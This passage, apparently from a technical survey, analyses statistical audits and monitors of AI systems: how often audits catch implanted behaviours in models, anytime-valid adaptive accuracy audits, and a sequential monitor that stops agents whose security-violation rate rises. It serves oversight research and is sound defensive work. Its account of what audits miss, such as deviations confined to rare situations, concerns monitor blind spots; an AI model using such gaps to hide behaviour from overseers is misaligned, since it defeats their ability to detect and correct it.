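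A failed search is weak evidence that nothing is there. Suppose 10% of models have a behaviour of this kind and an audit detects it 22.2% of the time, the rate for the hardest group. Even if the audit never raised a false alarm, a model that passed would still have an 8% chance of having the behaviour. At a 58% detection rate, that chance would be 4.5%. The false positive rate is unknown, because every model in the benchmark has an implanted behaviour and the auditor always makes ten guesses. An operator would have to check all ten. Further runs would add little if they kept missing the same behaviour.

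### Adaptive audits with valid error rates

An e-process keeps its false positive rate even if the auditor picks each new case based on earlier results. This is because the expected likelihood ratio for the next response is 1 in every case when the agent follows a known reference policy.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to audits of accuracy. The null hypothesis is that the system reaches a target accuracy in every group that makes up at least a given share of all cases (5% in the paper's experiments). At each step the auditor chooses a group, draws a random case from it and checks the system's answer.

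Suppose the target is 90% and the auditor tests it against an accuracy of 60%. A correct answer multiplies the evidence by 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.4/0.1 = 4. If the accuracy in the chosen group is exactly 90%, the expected factor is 0.9 × 0.67 + 0.1 × 4 = 1, and if the accuracy is higher, the expected factor is below 1. Therefore, if the null hypothesis is true, no choice of groups can make the evidence grow on average. With $\alpha$ at 5%, the auditor rejects the system when the evidence reaches 20, which happens if the first three answers are wrong.

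In simulations, an auditor who already knew the failing group could reach this verdict after 15 to 25 cases. A second experiment audited a system that extracts facts about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% of the time in individual categories. An auditor that learned from its results gradually concentrated on the weak categories and needed fewer notes than one with a fixed plan.

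Passing such an audit proves less than failing it. Zhou and colleagues define a pass as rejecting a second null hypothesis, that the auditor's own strategy finds a failing group within a budget of $m$ cases and stays on it. They prove that before case $m$, no valid test can pass a good system with probability higher than the test's error rate. A pass shows that the whole system is sound only in the limit as the budget grows, and only if the strategy would eventually find any failing group that exists. In the simulations, auditors with fixed plans often passed systems that had a failing group. These verdicts were correct about the auditor's strategy but would have been misleading about the system. Even an ideal pass would not rule out a deviation confined to one of 100,000 situations, because the null hypothesis concerns only groups that make up at least 5% of cases.

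### Certifying once or continuing to monitor

A single audit can also be too short to exclude a small increase in a common event. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, considers a certificate that an event rate has not risen from 0.45 to 0.46. A system at 0.45 should receive it with probability at least 95%, and a system at 0.46 with probability at most 0.625%. Meeting both requirements takes about 22,942 trials on average, by the same argument that gives the minimum detection time of a sequential test. The assessments in Singh's study allowed 40. The required number of trials scales with the inverse square of the increase, so excluding a rise to 0.55 takes about 230.

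The certificate describes the agent only during the assessment, however many trials it uses. If the event rate later rises from 45% to 55%, the next 1,000 tasks will contain about 100 extra events, which the earlier trials cannot reveal. Detecting such a change requires continued monitoring rather than a stricter test before release. Monitoring also removes the problem of an unrepresentative test mix, because it observes the agent in actual use. If 10% of the car's trips are in snow, monitoring about 30 trips gives a 95% chance of observing at least one in snow.

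Singh proposes a monitor for the next $H$ tasks that averages the likelihood ratios of $H$ evenly spaced event rates above a reference rate $p_0$. When the average reaches $1/\alpha$, the operator stops the agent for good. Suppose that after $t$ tasks there have been $x$ more events than the expected $p_0t$. By Pinsker's inequality, the likelihood ratio for the observed rate is then at least $e^{2x^2/t}$. A candidate close to that rate has a weight of $1/H$ in the average, so the alarm comes at about $2x^2/t=\ln(H/\alpha)$ at the latest. The excess therefore stays below about

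$$\sqrt{\tfrac12 H\ln(H/\alpha)},$$

with small corrections for the gaps between candidates and for the event that triggers the alarm. This holds for any pattern of events, including one that changes halfway through. With $p_0=0.45$ and $\alpha$ at 5%, the full bound is about 21 extra events in 100 tasks and 251 in 10,000, so the permitted excess falls from 21% of tasks to 2.5%. The guarantee requires a trustworthy record of every outcome, and it cannot undo harm that occurs before the alarm.

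Singh tested the monitor in 48 simulated deployments of 24 tasks each, with a deliberately raised rate of security violations. Monitoring reduced the average number of violations per deployment from 12.00 to 3.81, compared with 4.71 for a monitor with a single fixed alternative.

Part of this gain comes from running fewer tasks. The monitor stopped 45 of the 48 deployments early, and the average number of tasks executed fell from 24.00 to 12.21. At the unmonitored rate of one violation in two tasks, 12.21 tasks would have contained about 6.1 violations, so the missing tasks alone would account for roughly 70% of the reduction. In 48 further deployments without the raised rate, the monitor gave no false alarms, which is compatible with an underlying false alarm rate of up to about 6% per deployment.
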